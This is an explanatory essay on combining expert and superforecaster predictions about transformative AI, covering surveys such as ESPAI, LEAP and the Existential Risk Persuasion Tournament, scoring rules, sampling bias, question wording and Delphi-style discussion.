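# Combining Expert Forecasts about Transformative AI When the Experts Disagree

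## What experts forecast about transformative AI, and how far apart they are

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when, or whether, anyone will build it, and there are no past cases to base an estimate on. Governments and readers who want a date or a risk figure therefore turn to experts, but the experts' dates differ by decades, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from 0% to 100%. Forecast aggregation combines many such answers into something usable. Researchers do this with survey data, forecasting platforms such as Metaculus do it with their users' predictions, and science-policy bodies do it, mostly in words, when they report what a field believes.

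Experts' forecasts come in three forms. Some give the probability of an event by a date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for example, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Other forecasts give a whole timeline, with a probability for every year. The third form is the probability of a catastrophe such as human extinction. This is also the probability of an event, but it needs separate handling because the outcome has no precedent and many of the answers are so close to zero that the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a great deal.

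These forecasts come from domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts, such as machine-learning researchers or economists of technology, are on a panel because they know the subject. Superforecasters are there because they scored high on accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, often on geopolitics, and they may know little about AI.

Three projects recur in the literature. ESPAI, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, surveys AI researchers; AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. XPT, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought domain experts and superforecasters together in 2022 to forecast and argue with one another. LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has repeatedly surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute ran XPT and runs LEAP.

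### Odds, curves and scores

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one to four. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is −1.39 for 20%, 0 for 50% and +1.39 for 80%. They spread out probabilities near 0% and 100%, where a difference of a few percentage points can be a large proportional change in the odds. Going from 50% to 59% raises the odds from 1 to 1.44, while going from 90% to 99% raises them from 9 to 99.

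A timeline is a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives the probability that an event will have happened by each year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the typical expert gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2039, 50% by 2050 (the median) and 75% by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, advises against publishing the median year alone and prefers to give two points on the curve. This is good advice because a steep curve and an almost flat one can reach 50% in the same year, yet call for quite different preparations.

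A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. If they give 20% to each of fifty events, for example, about ten should occur. Measuring calibration takes many questions with known answers. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be of little use, because anyone who knows that a fifth of such events occur can say 20% every time.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of an individual forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% expects a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.160 by saying so, and 0.170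 by saying 10%.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The same 20% forecast scores 1.61 if the event happens. This score also rewards honesty, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. Suppose a catastrophe happens after one forecaster has said 1% and another 0.1%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecast of 0% would get an infinitely bad score. A forecast that nothing will happen by 2100 can't be graded with either score until 2100 has passed, so any claim about these forecasters' accuracy has to rest on other questions that resolve sooner.

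### Current estimates

AI Impacts held its latest ESPAI round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, when the answers were more than eighteen months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the main results. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the forecasts of a small group that revises its dates several times a year. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* summarises a Delphi study of 272 experts by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative. In a Delphi study, experts rate each risk anonymously over several rounds and read one another's reasons between rounds. The most recent poll of researchers is also the least substantial, an online survey of 103 people by the news site Cybernews, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc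 al AI*.

| Forecasters | Asked | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists: a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
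| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| ESPAI researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2042 |
| ESPAI researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Full automation of labour (FAOL): for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2098 |
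| Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | Early 2026 | Automated coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Researchers polled by Cybernews (Playtech) | October 2026 | AGI: a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 22.3% say it already exists |
| ESPAI researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment; no date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
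| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | May–June 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Delphi panel (IDM) | Late 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

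### Differences that come from the question

The 56-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts comes from a single survey. By the survey's definitions, the two dates should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do what any occupation requires. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so wide, but think that the definitions and the form of the questions explain part of it. Quoting only one of the two dates amounts to choosing a conclusion, and Adamczewski found that the earlier date, for HLMI, has been quoted far more widely.

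Kokotajlo's mid-2028 and LEAP's 2050 are more than twenty years apart, but they are dates for different events. Kokotajlo's is for an automated coder, which replaces one profession inside an AI company. LEAP's is for AGI that beats strong professionals in law, medicine, accountancy and every other office job, at a limited price. In a later update, the AI Futures forecasters also made their dates conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown by governments. LEAP's 2050 applies only to futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, so the overall median must come later. The researchers in the Cybernews poll who think that AGI already exists were given a looser definition, and some of them could consistently accept 2050 for LEAP's version.

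LEAP's AGI question is also an intersubjective question, meaning that its answer depends on what other forecasters say rather than on an outside event. Readers easily miss this. LEAP's first report gave 23% as the probability of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, but experts had predicted what share of the panel would judge that scenario the closest match. An expert who is certain that progress will be slow can still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the panel, the Institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

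Forecasts of catastrophe use definitions ranging from 50 deaths to a million deaths, the death of a tenth of humanity, and extinction. Most of the spread in the published figures disappears when forecasts are compared only with others that use the same definition. Some forecasts still can't be compared. One panel gave each of eighteen risks a chance above 10%. The chance that at least one occurs is then only a little over 10% if they would all occur in the same futures, but at least 85% if they are independent. LEAP's experts gave their smaller harm event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. That falls within the first panel's range, so the two panels may disagree strongly or hardly at all.

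Conditions can change a forecast as much as definitions do. With the same definition and panel, LEAP's median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Public statements by individual researchers are seldom specified even this well. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of them. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because these figures differ in horizon and conditions, their average would not be the probability of any defined event.

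### Disagreement that remains when the question is the same

Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, writes of a 50% chance that "we all die". The median researcher in ESPAI gave 10% to a broader outcome that also includes permanent disempowerment. That researcher's probability for "we all die" alone should be no higher than 10%, so the two would still disagree if they used the same definition.

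Large surveys show the same division. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed 1,321 researchers' answers to the same question in the 2023 round. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. In the next round, in December 2024, the median rose to 10%, but answers still varied widely, with a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile of 25% (Hanania, *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*). The odds implied by the upper quartile are 33 times those implied by the lower.

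Disagreement among experts is different from the uncertainty of a single expert, though either can produce a published curve with a gentle slope. Adamczewski merged the 2023 HLMI and FAOL answers into one curve, in which the median expert gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048. That figure reflects how unsure a typical expert is. The middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 60% for the same year, which shows how much they disagree. They were even more divided on FAOL alone. For both 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of answers near zero and another near 100%.

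Domain experts and superforecasters sometimes differ as groups, though not always in the same direction. Kauk notes that superforecasters in XPT put existential risk from AI at roughly a tenth of the experts' estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that AI progress would soon speed up enough to fit the advances of 2018 to 2024 into two years. In LEAP's eighth wave, however, superforecasters put AGI three years earlier than the experts did, and they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. The LEAP question closest to transformative AI itself ranks AI in 2040 against past technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% probability to the two highest levels (agriculture is an example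 of the lower one), and superforecasters gave 31.5%.

Experts disagree about which dangers matter as well as how large they are. The Delphi panel chose its top three concerns from 24 risks, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, reached only 26.8%.

### What the combined number is for

Anyone who combines these forecasts into one number has to say what it is for, because a method that suits one purpose may not suit another. The number may be a best estimate of the truth, which can be checked against later events. It may be an input to a decision, to be weighed against costs. Or it may be a description of opinion, showing what a field thinks and how divided it is.

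The risk answers of December 2024 had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median describes the middle researcher exactly, but it can be a poor guide to policy. If a precaution costs 12 units and would avert a catastrophe costing 100, a government using the median calculates an expected loss of 10 and declines, while one using the mean calculates 18.3 and buys. The median serves badly here because it does not depend on how high the upper half of the answers go. If every respondent above 10% moved to 90%, the median would stay the same, but a government that gives each respondent an equal chance of being right would have to consider the danger far greater. The mean would reflect that change, though it is nearly twice the middle researcher's answer. IDM notes that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Under such a rule, the choice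 of average can determine whether a risk counts as intolerable.

There is no special reason to treat either number as the best estimate. More than a thousand researchers who have read the same papers may collectively know little more than fifty of those researchers would, and the whole group may be biased in the same direction. Averaging their answers cannot correct for shared information or shared bias.

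In November 2026, Kauk put ESPAI's extinction question to 241 large language models. Their median answer was 10.0%, the same as that of the researchers in the latest survey, but the middle 90% of the models' answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk thinks it plausible that the models reproduce an average of what people have written. An official who consulted them to learn what experts believe would get a fair idea of the median but would not learn that the field is split.

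## Who is asked and how the question is worded

Two surveys can use the same definition and still get different answers because they reached different people or asked the question in a different form. An analyst can't correct for this afterwards by choosing a better way to average the answers, since every pooling formula starts from the answers the surveys collected.

### Drawing a panel

There is no register of AI experts, so surveyors choose whom to ask from a substitute list, called the sampling frame. A survey can describe only the views of the people on that list. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) points out that most earlier surveys of AI experts, including ESPAI, drew on people who had published at leading AI conferences. These researchers know the technology, but the date of transformative AI also depends on costs, investment and adoption.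 A conference list misses most economists and policy researchers, as well as company engineers who don't publish.

Murphy and colleagues therefore recruited LEAP's experts from four professions. They chose computer scientists who were among the most cited in their age group or had written top-rated conference papers. They found economists through cited work on AI and technology, an existing panel of prominent US economists, and the programmes of conferences on the economics of AI. They found industry staff through the contributor lists of leading models and at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. For policy, they listed 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within them, and picked five researchers at random from each. They then added names to all four lists to reach the numbers they wanted.

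| Profession | People on the lists | Took part | Share taking part | Panel members by current job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| AI industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| AI policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% | 339 |

The last column covers the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, sorted by where they work now. A researcher the team found through a computer-science paper therefore counts as industry if they have since joined an AI company. The column probably also includes people who came by referral. Professors make up 41 of the 76 computer scientists and 54 of the 68 economists. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

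Policy researchers make up more than a third of the panel. To stop them from dominating, Murphy and colleagues give each profession a quarter of the total weight, so before any other adjustment, one economist counts as much as 1.75 policy researchers. This is a choice about whose opinion matters, and no data could show that it is correct. It has mattered little so far, because the four professions gave similar forecasts in the first three surveys.

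Referrals added 172 invitations. People tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do, so the LEAP team asked each member for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. A recommended person also had to fit one of the other lists or have at least 1,000 academic citations (300 for students and recent graduates).

### Who answers

The error that non-response causes in a survey depends on how much the people who answer differ from those who don't. If a share r of the people invited respond, and their average forecast is higher than non-respondents' by d, then the survey's average is too high by (1 − r) × d. When only 7% take part and the two groups differ by 10 percentage points, the error is 0.93 × 10, or 9.3 points. If the groups don't differ, non-response causes no error at any response rate. Researchers can't observe d directly, because non-respondents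 gave no forecasts, so they compare the two groups on things they can look up, such as age, employer and citations.

Murphy and colleagues report that the researchers who answered the 2016 round of ESPAI had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than those who did not, and that such researchers tended to expect HLMI sooner. The 2016 dates may therefore have been somewhat earlier than the field's. The survey team did not reweight the answers to correct for this. Müller and Bostrom's 2014 survey had a different bias, since people working on the theory of AI were more likely to answer and also more worried about AI's effects.

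The people who answered LEAP's first survey were twice as likely as those on the original invitation list to have ties to Effective Altruism (28% against 14%), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The researchers defined these ties broadly to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or catastrophic risk. Staff of leading AI laboratories were less than half as common among respondents as on the list (8% against 18%). Murphy and colleagues mention that some panel members also skip questions because they have inside information, so the people who know most about a company's next model may be the least able to forecast it in public.

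Their correction, called raking, gives each respondent a weight and adjusts the weights until the weighted panel resembles the list on every chosen characteristic. If the only adjustment is to raise the share of laboratory staff from 8% to 18%, each of them counts 18/8 = 2.25 times and everyone else counts 82/92 = 0.89 times. Suppose that laboratory staff give an event a 40% probability on average and everyone else gives it 20%. The correction then raises the overall average from 21.6% to 23.6%. The twenty-point difference between the groups moves the result by only two points because the correction shifts only a tenth of the total weight.

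It is therefore not very surprising that reweighting left LEAP's main results almost unchanged. The two imbalances may also have offset each other, if people with ties to Effective Altruism and people in the laboratories both expect faster progress than the rest. But raking can't detect the bias that matters most, because it is valid only if the laboratory staff who answered think like those who ignored the invitation. Someone who finds forecasting AI pointless is unlikely to join a panel that does it every month, and weighting by age or employer can't correct for the absence of that view.

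Experts also drop out. The number completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by 4% between the second and third. LEAP pays experts about $167 for each survey, which takes the typical expert 44 minutes. The pay probably helps keep experts on the panel, though it must matter less to a well-paid engineer than to a think-tank researcher.

### Two samples of economists

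A comparison from early 2026 suggests how much the sample can matter. A survey on the economic effects of AI, run from October 2025 through February 2026, covered three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and compresses years of research into months or less, while robots do housework faster than people. LEAP put a shortened version of the survey to its panel between 9 February and 2 March 2026. The median economist gave the rapid scenario 10% in the economic survey and 20% in LEAP.

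| Median forecast | Slow: economic survey | Slow: LEAP | Rapid: economic survey | Rapid: LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39.9% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| AI industry and policy professionals | 30% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 40.5% | 26% | 10% | 15% |
| General public | 30% | 28% | 19% | 20% |

The panels differ most obviously in their mix of professions. Economists made up 57% of the experts in the economic survey and 23% in LEAP. This could help explain a gap between the panels' overall medians, but not a gap between their economists. The economists also differed. LEAP had looked for people who study AI, and 44% of its original economists worked at top-50 institutions. In the economic survey, 62% of the economists belonged to a group chosen for work on growth and technology in general, and only 35% to the group chosen for work on AI. People who choose to study the economics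 of AI may do so because they expect a lot from it.

Timing may also have contributed. Some answers to the economic survey were up to four months older than LEAP's, and opinions could have changed in between. But if news about AI had changed everyone's opinions, the public's median should have risen too, and it hardly did.

The effect of the wording is harder to judge. The economic survey asked for the probability that "rapid" would be the scenario most often chosen by a panel of experts in 2030. LEAP's original question asked for a different quantity, the share of its panel that would choose "rapid". Suppose an economist sees a 10% chance that 80% of the panel will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects about 13% to choose it. That economist should answer 10% to the economic survey's question and about 20% to LEAP's original one. The LEAP survey of February 2026 was a shortened version of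 the economic survey, so it probably used the newer wording, in which case wording doesn't explain the gap. If it kept LEAP's original wording, the difference in wording could explain the whole gap, even if respondents to the two surveys held identical beliefs.

The two samples disagreed mainly about how likely rapid progress is, and much less about its effects. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.3% a year up to 2030 in the economic survey and by 3.0% in LEAP.

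The economic survey also had selection problems. Its researchers sent more than 2,200 invitations to industry staff, some of them duplicates, and got 27 industry participants. Among the economists, 26% of respondents had more than twenty years of experience, compared with 57% of the people on the sampling lists, and 35% lived in North America, compared with 55% of those on the lists. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and location. After reweighting, the most heavily weighted answer counted thirteen times as much as the least, and a single economist accounted for 6% of the total weight.

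Here the correction made a visible difference, but it didn't consistently make AI look more or less disruptive. It lowered the growth that economists expected by 2050 under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5% a year, which suggests less disruption, and the share of American adults they expected to be working or looking for work in the same scenario from 58% to 55%, which suggests more. Both changes are small compared with the economists' own uncertainty. A panel of sixty or seventy people can't support much finer corrections, because correcting for each additional characteristic puts more weight on fewer answers.

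### Asking for a year or a probability

The wording of a question can move answers further than any of these corrections. ESPAI asks about each milestone in two forms, and each form goes to half of the respondents. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents give the number of years until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having become feasible. In the fixed-years form, they give the chance that it will be feasible within 10 years, 20 years, and 40 or 50 years. Both forms ask for points on the same curve, so for a consistent person they should agree. Adamczewski sets out the raw medians from the 2023 survey:

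| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and their median answer was 20 years away. It asked others for the chance within 20 years, and their median answer was 30%. This second group's median did not reach 50% until 40 years. The form of the question alone therefore doubled the median wait, moving the date from 2043 to 2063. The two groups were halves of the same survey, so the gap is unlikely to reflect different kinds of people.

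Across the survey, asking for probabilities at fixed years produces later forecasts than asking for the year when the probability reaches a fixed level. For the job of retail salesperson, about 85% of those asked for a 50% year chose 2043 or earlier, while those asked for a probability for 2043 gave a median answer of only 50%. One guess is that people asked for a year start from the present and count forward, while people asked for a probability start near zero and raise it. The data don't show which form comes closer to what people believe, or whether they held a definite belief before they were asked.

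Anyone comparing surveys needs to know which question form each used. A survey that asks only for years would make the field appear to expect transformative AI sooner than one that asks only for probabilities, even if the same people answered both. For risks as small as human extinction, the choice between asking for a percentage and asking for odds of one in some number has had a far larger effect.

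### Tasks and occupations

The HLMI and FAOL columns differ even more. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 50% chance within 70. Among those who gave probabilities, the chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The researchers combined the two forms of each question and published medians of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years. A gap nearly as wide appeared in the December 2024 round, so it is not peculiar to one sample.

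The definitions don't explain such a gap, since occupations consist of tasks. Both concern feasibility rather than adoption and exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

As Adamczewski notes, only the HLMI questions tell respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. This assumption should make the HLMI forecasts earlier, but it can't explain much of the gap. If a respondent gives HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years assuming no disruption, and accepts that HLMI implies FAOL, their chance of FAOL within 20 years must be at least 30% times their chance of no disruption. To give FAOL only a 2% chance, they would have to think a disruption is at least 93% likely.

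The order of the questions may matter more. Before respondents reach the FAOL question, they forecast when particular jobs, such as truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, will be automated. This may remind them how many kinds of work there are and how hard some of it would be for a machine, so that they date FAOL by the job they expect to be automated last. The HLMI questions are logically just as demanding, since they ask about "every task", but they don't make respondents go through the hard cases. On this reading, the FAOL answers are the more considered ones. But thinking about familiar jobs may instead make it harder to imagine a machine general enough to do all of them, in which case the FAOL dates are too late. Asking about FAOL before the individual jobs could help to separate the two explanations.

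### Averaging across wordings

Adamczewski recommends using his merged HLMI and FAOL curve as the survey's single headline forecast. Because there were fewer FAOL answers, he resamples them to give both questions equal weight. The merged curve reaches 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

The practical case for combining the HLMI and FAOL results is strong. Readers will remember only one number, and if the researchers publish two, readers can take the one that suits them. Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cite the 2023 survey and found that six gave only HLMI, one gave both, none gave only FAOL, and the rest gave neither. He also points out that the survey's researchers already average across wordings when they merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms before publishing either result. Someone who objects to all such averaging would have to publish four timelines without choosing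 among them.

Averaging the HLMI and FAOL answers can also cancel part of the error if one wording makes people's forecasts too early and the other makes them too late. But nobody knows whether people's true opinion lies between the two answers. If both are too early or both too late, the average is worse than one of them. The average also depends on which questions the surveyors happened to write. If they had added a third wording that produced dates like FAOL's, the average would be later, although nobody's beliefs would have changed.

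Adamczewski acknowledges a more basic objection. When expert opinion shifts this much with the wording, a purist could call it undefined or unstable rather than say that the experts disagree. The wide range of answers around his combined forecast comes partly from disagreement between people and partly from their having answered different questions. If every respondent had seen the same wording, the range would probably be narrower.

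It is reasonable to merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers because they describe the same event and differ only in which number the respondent supplies, though merging them requires fitting a full curve to each person's three answers. HLMI and FAOL are less alike because their assumptions and preceding questions differ. A combined date of 2073 is 26 years after the HLMI median of 2047 and 43 years before the FAOL median of 2116, so a survey that publishes the combined date should print the separate medians beside it. A government that has to act on the answers should check whether it would make the same decision for 2047 and 2116, because if it wouldn't, the combined date hides the information it most needs.

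### Scenarios as anchors

The way scenarios are described can shift answers too. None of LEAP's three scenarios for 2030 describes a future in which AI hardly improves. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, write literature reviews at the level of a capable doctoral student, and make three-minute songs as good as a major label's. Household robots in some modern homes can load a dishwasher with occasional help.

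Yarrow (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, argues that the survey's lowest option is already very ambitious, close to AGI or already there. Respondents may take it as the floor of reasonable opinion and place their own answers above it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The number of options can also affect answers. Someone with no strong view who spreads their probability evenly gives "rapid" 33% when there are three scenarios, but 25% when there is a fourth describing near-stagnation.

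A LEAP report author replied in the comments, noting that such posts are not the Institute's official position. The question asks which scenario matches reality best, so a respondent who expects stagnation can choose "slow", and the author trusted the panel to understand this. More scenarios would have made the survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. The team had tested a version with a section on current capabilities. The author thought other LEAP questions covered the low end better, including one that compares AI with past technologies. Some respondents had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the "slow" scenario. The author agreed that the published results should have included the words "best matching", and said that the Institute was testing for framing effects within LEAP.

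Benjamin Tereick, a grantmaker who had recommended funding for the Institute, offered a different defence. He argued that experts evidently did not regard "slow" as a high bar, because they had expected only 28% of the panel to choose it. Yarrow answered that an anchored panel might produce that result. If the figure had been 95%, a defender could have said that the experts had not been swayed by the framing.

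Yarrow has the stronger argument. Answers to a single version of a question can't show whether that version biased them, just as the HLMI answers alone could not have revealed the gap between HLMI and FAOL. This holds whether the "slow" scenario proves hard or easy to reach. The scenarios could therefore have distorted the answers, but we don't know whether they did or by how much. Researchers could test this directly by giving half of the panel a fourth option with little or no progress and measuring how much probability it takes from "rapid". The economic survey used the same three scenarios, so any such bias would affect its 10% as well as LEAP's 20%.

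Background information can also act as an anchor. LEAP shows respondents past data where it exists, which helps people who don't know the current figure. For the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, it showed 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, which is nine times the figure shown but about 4.4 times the revised midpoint. The panel might have given a different forecast if it had seen the revised figure.

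Surveyors can catch some misunderstandings by going back to respondents. The economic survey was checked for answers that contradicted each other, such as an overall growth forecast higher than the same person's forecast under every scenario. Economists, AI professionals and superforecasters who had given such answers received an email asking them to check their answers and change only those that didn't reflect what they believed. Those who spent a long time on this could claim another $50. The analysis excluded 3 of the 69 economists because their forecasts of economic growth to 2030 were still contradictory. The same rule removed 106 of the 401 members of the public, who had not been contacted. These exclusions barely changed the medians in either group.

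## Letting experts argue and scoring them against one another

Sending contradictory answers back to respondents can make each person's answers consistent, but it doesn't tell them what the others know. One economist may have read a paper that the rest of the panel missed. If the experts exchange reasons before giving a final answer, they can spread that knowledge, along with any mistakes, to the rest of the panel.

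### The Delphi method

The Delphi method is the best-known formal procedure for such an exchange. Each expert first writes down an estimate and the reasons for it in private. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary, usually the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the main reasons. After reading it, each expert keeps or revises their estimate. The organisers can repeat the cycle until the answers stop changing much.

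Having experts make their first forecasts privately prevents the first speaker from influencing everyone else's forecast. Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one, and lets the famous one change their mind without embarrassment. Sharing the reasons behind the forecasts matters most, because experts who see only that they are far from the median may move towards it just because they are outnumbered.

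Agreement at the end of a Delphi study is not evidence that the answer is right. Discussion improves the combined forecast only when it moves the mean towards the truth. Suppose three experts forecast that AI will do 10%, 20% and 30% of the work in some job by 2030, and the true figure turns out to be 40%. Their squared errors are 900, 400 and 100, an average of 467. That average equals the squared error of their mean forecast (400) plus the variance of their forecasts (67). If discussion brings all three to 20%, the average expert's squared error falls from 467 to 400, but the panel's mean is as wrong as before, and three identical answers look more trustworthy than three different ones. If the expert at 10% argues best and wins over the other two, the panel's squared error rises from 400 to 900.

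Working in teams made people's forecasts more accurate in the geopolitical tournaments that identified the first superforecasters. But those questions resolved within a year or two, so forecasters could learn which kinds of argument tended to fail, and nobody gets that feedback on a forecast about 2100.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tested whether argument would bring forecasters closer to agreement without that feedback. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. About half were superforecasters and half were domain experts (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023). Ezra Karger, an economist and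 research director at the Institute who helped design the tournament, calls the experts a convenience sample in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He says about 500 people applied, and research assistants judged who counted as an expert.

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams and asked for another revision. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. The private first stage resembles Delphi, but participants then argued with one another directly. Over the four stages, they wrote more than five million words of explanation.

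The organisers paid for both persuasion and accuracy. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. The organisers also set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, on questions that would resolve by then. They could not do this for the year 2100, so on the long-run questions they asked for an unrewarded forecast and separately rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say.

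The XPT defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. At the start, the AI experts' median probability that AI would cause this by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. At the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank by more than half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but by less than a fifth in log-odds, from 2.54 to 2.09. If a government multiplied the probability of such a disaster by the harm it would cause, the result would still be about eight times higher with the experts' median than with the superforecasters'.

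The superforecasters started far below the experts and lowered their forecasts further, so the gap narrowed only because the experts lowered theirs by more. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion might explain the experts' change, but so might the growing public attention to AI safety at the time.

Dropout makes the change in forecasts between the first and last stages harder to interpret, because more experts than superforecasters left before the end. If seven experts say 1%, 2%, 3%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 12%, and the two most worried leave, the median falls from 6% to 3% even though nobody changed their mind. Karger thinks the people who left would not have changed their forecasts much, and he trusts the groups' overall figures more than the measured change.

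Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, blamed the format. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account. He thought the organisers spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and he wanted to concentrate on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might pass human ability. He also noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, saw some excellent ones and some very poor ones. Sometimes an expert would cite the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster would reply that this was one man's opinion, and the argument would end there.

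Different expectations about near-term progress explain little of the gap. The two groups barely differed in their forecasts of AI performance on three benchmarks by 2030, and they were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median rose only to 1% when they were told to assume AGI by 2070. That is still a third of the experts' figure, which did not assume AGI by that date.

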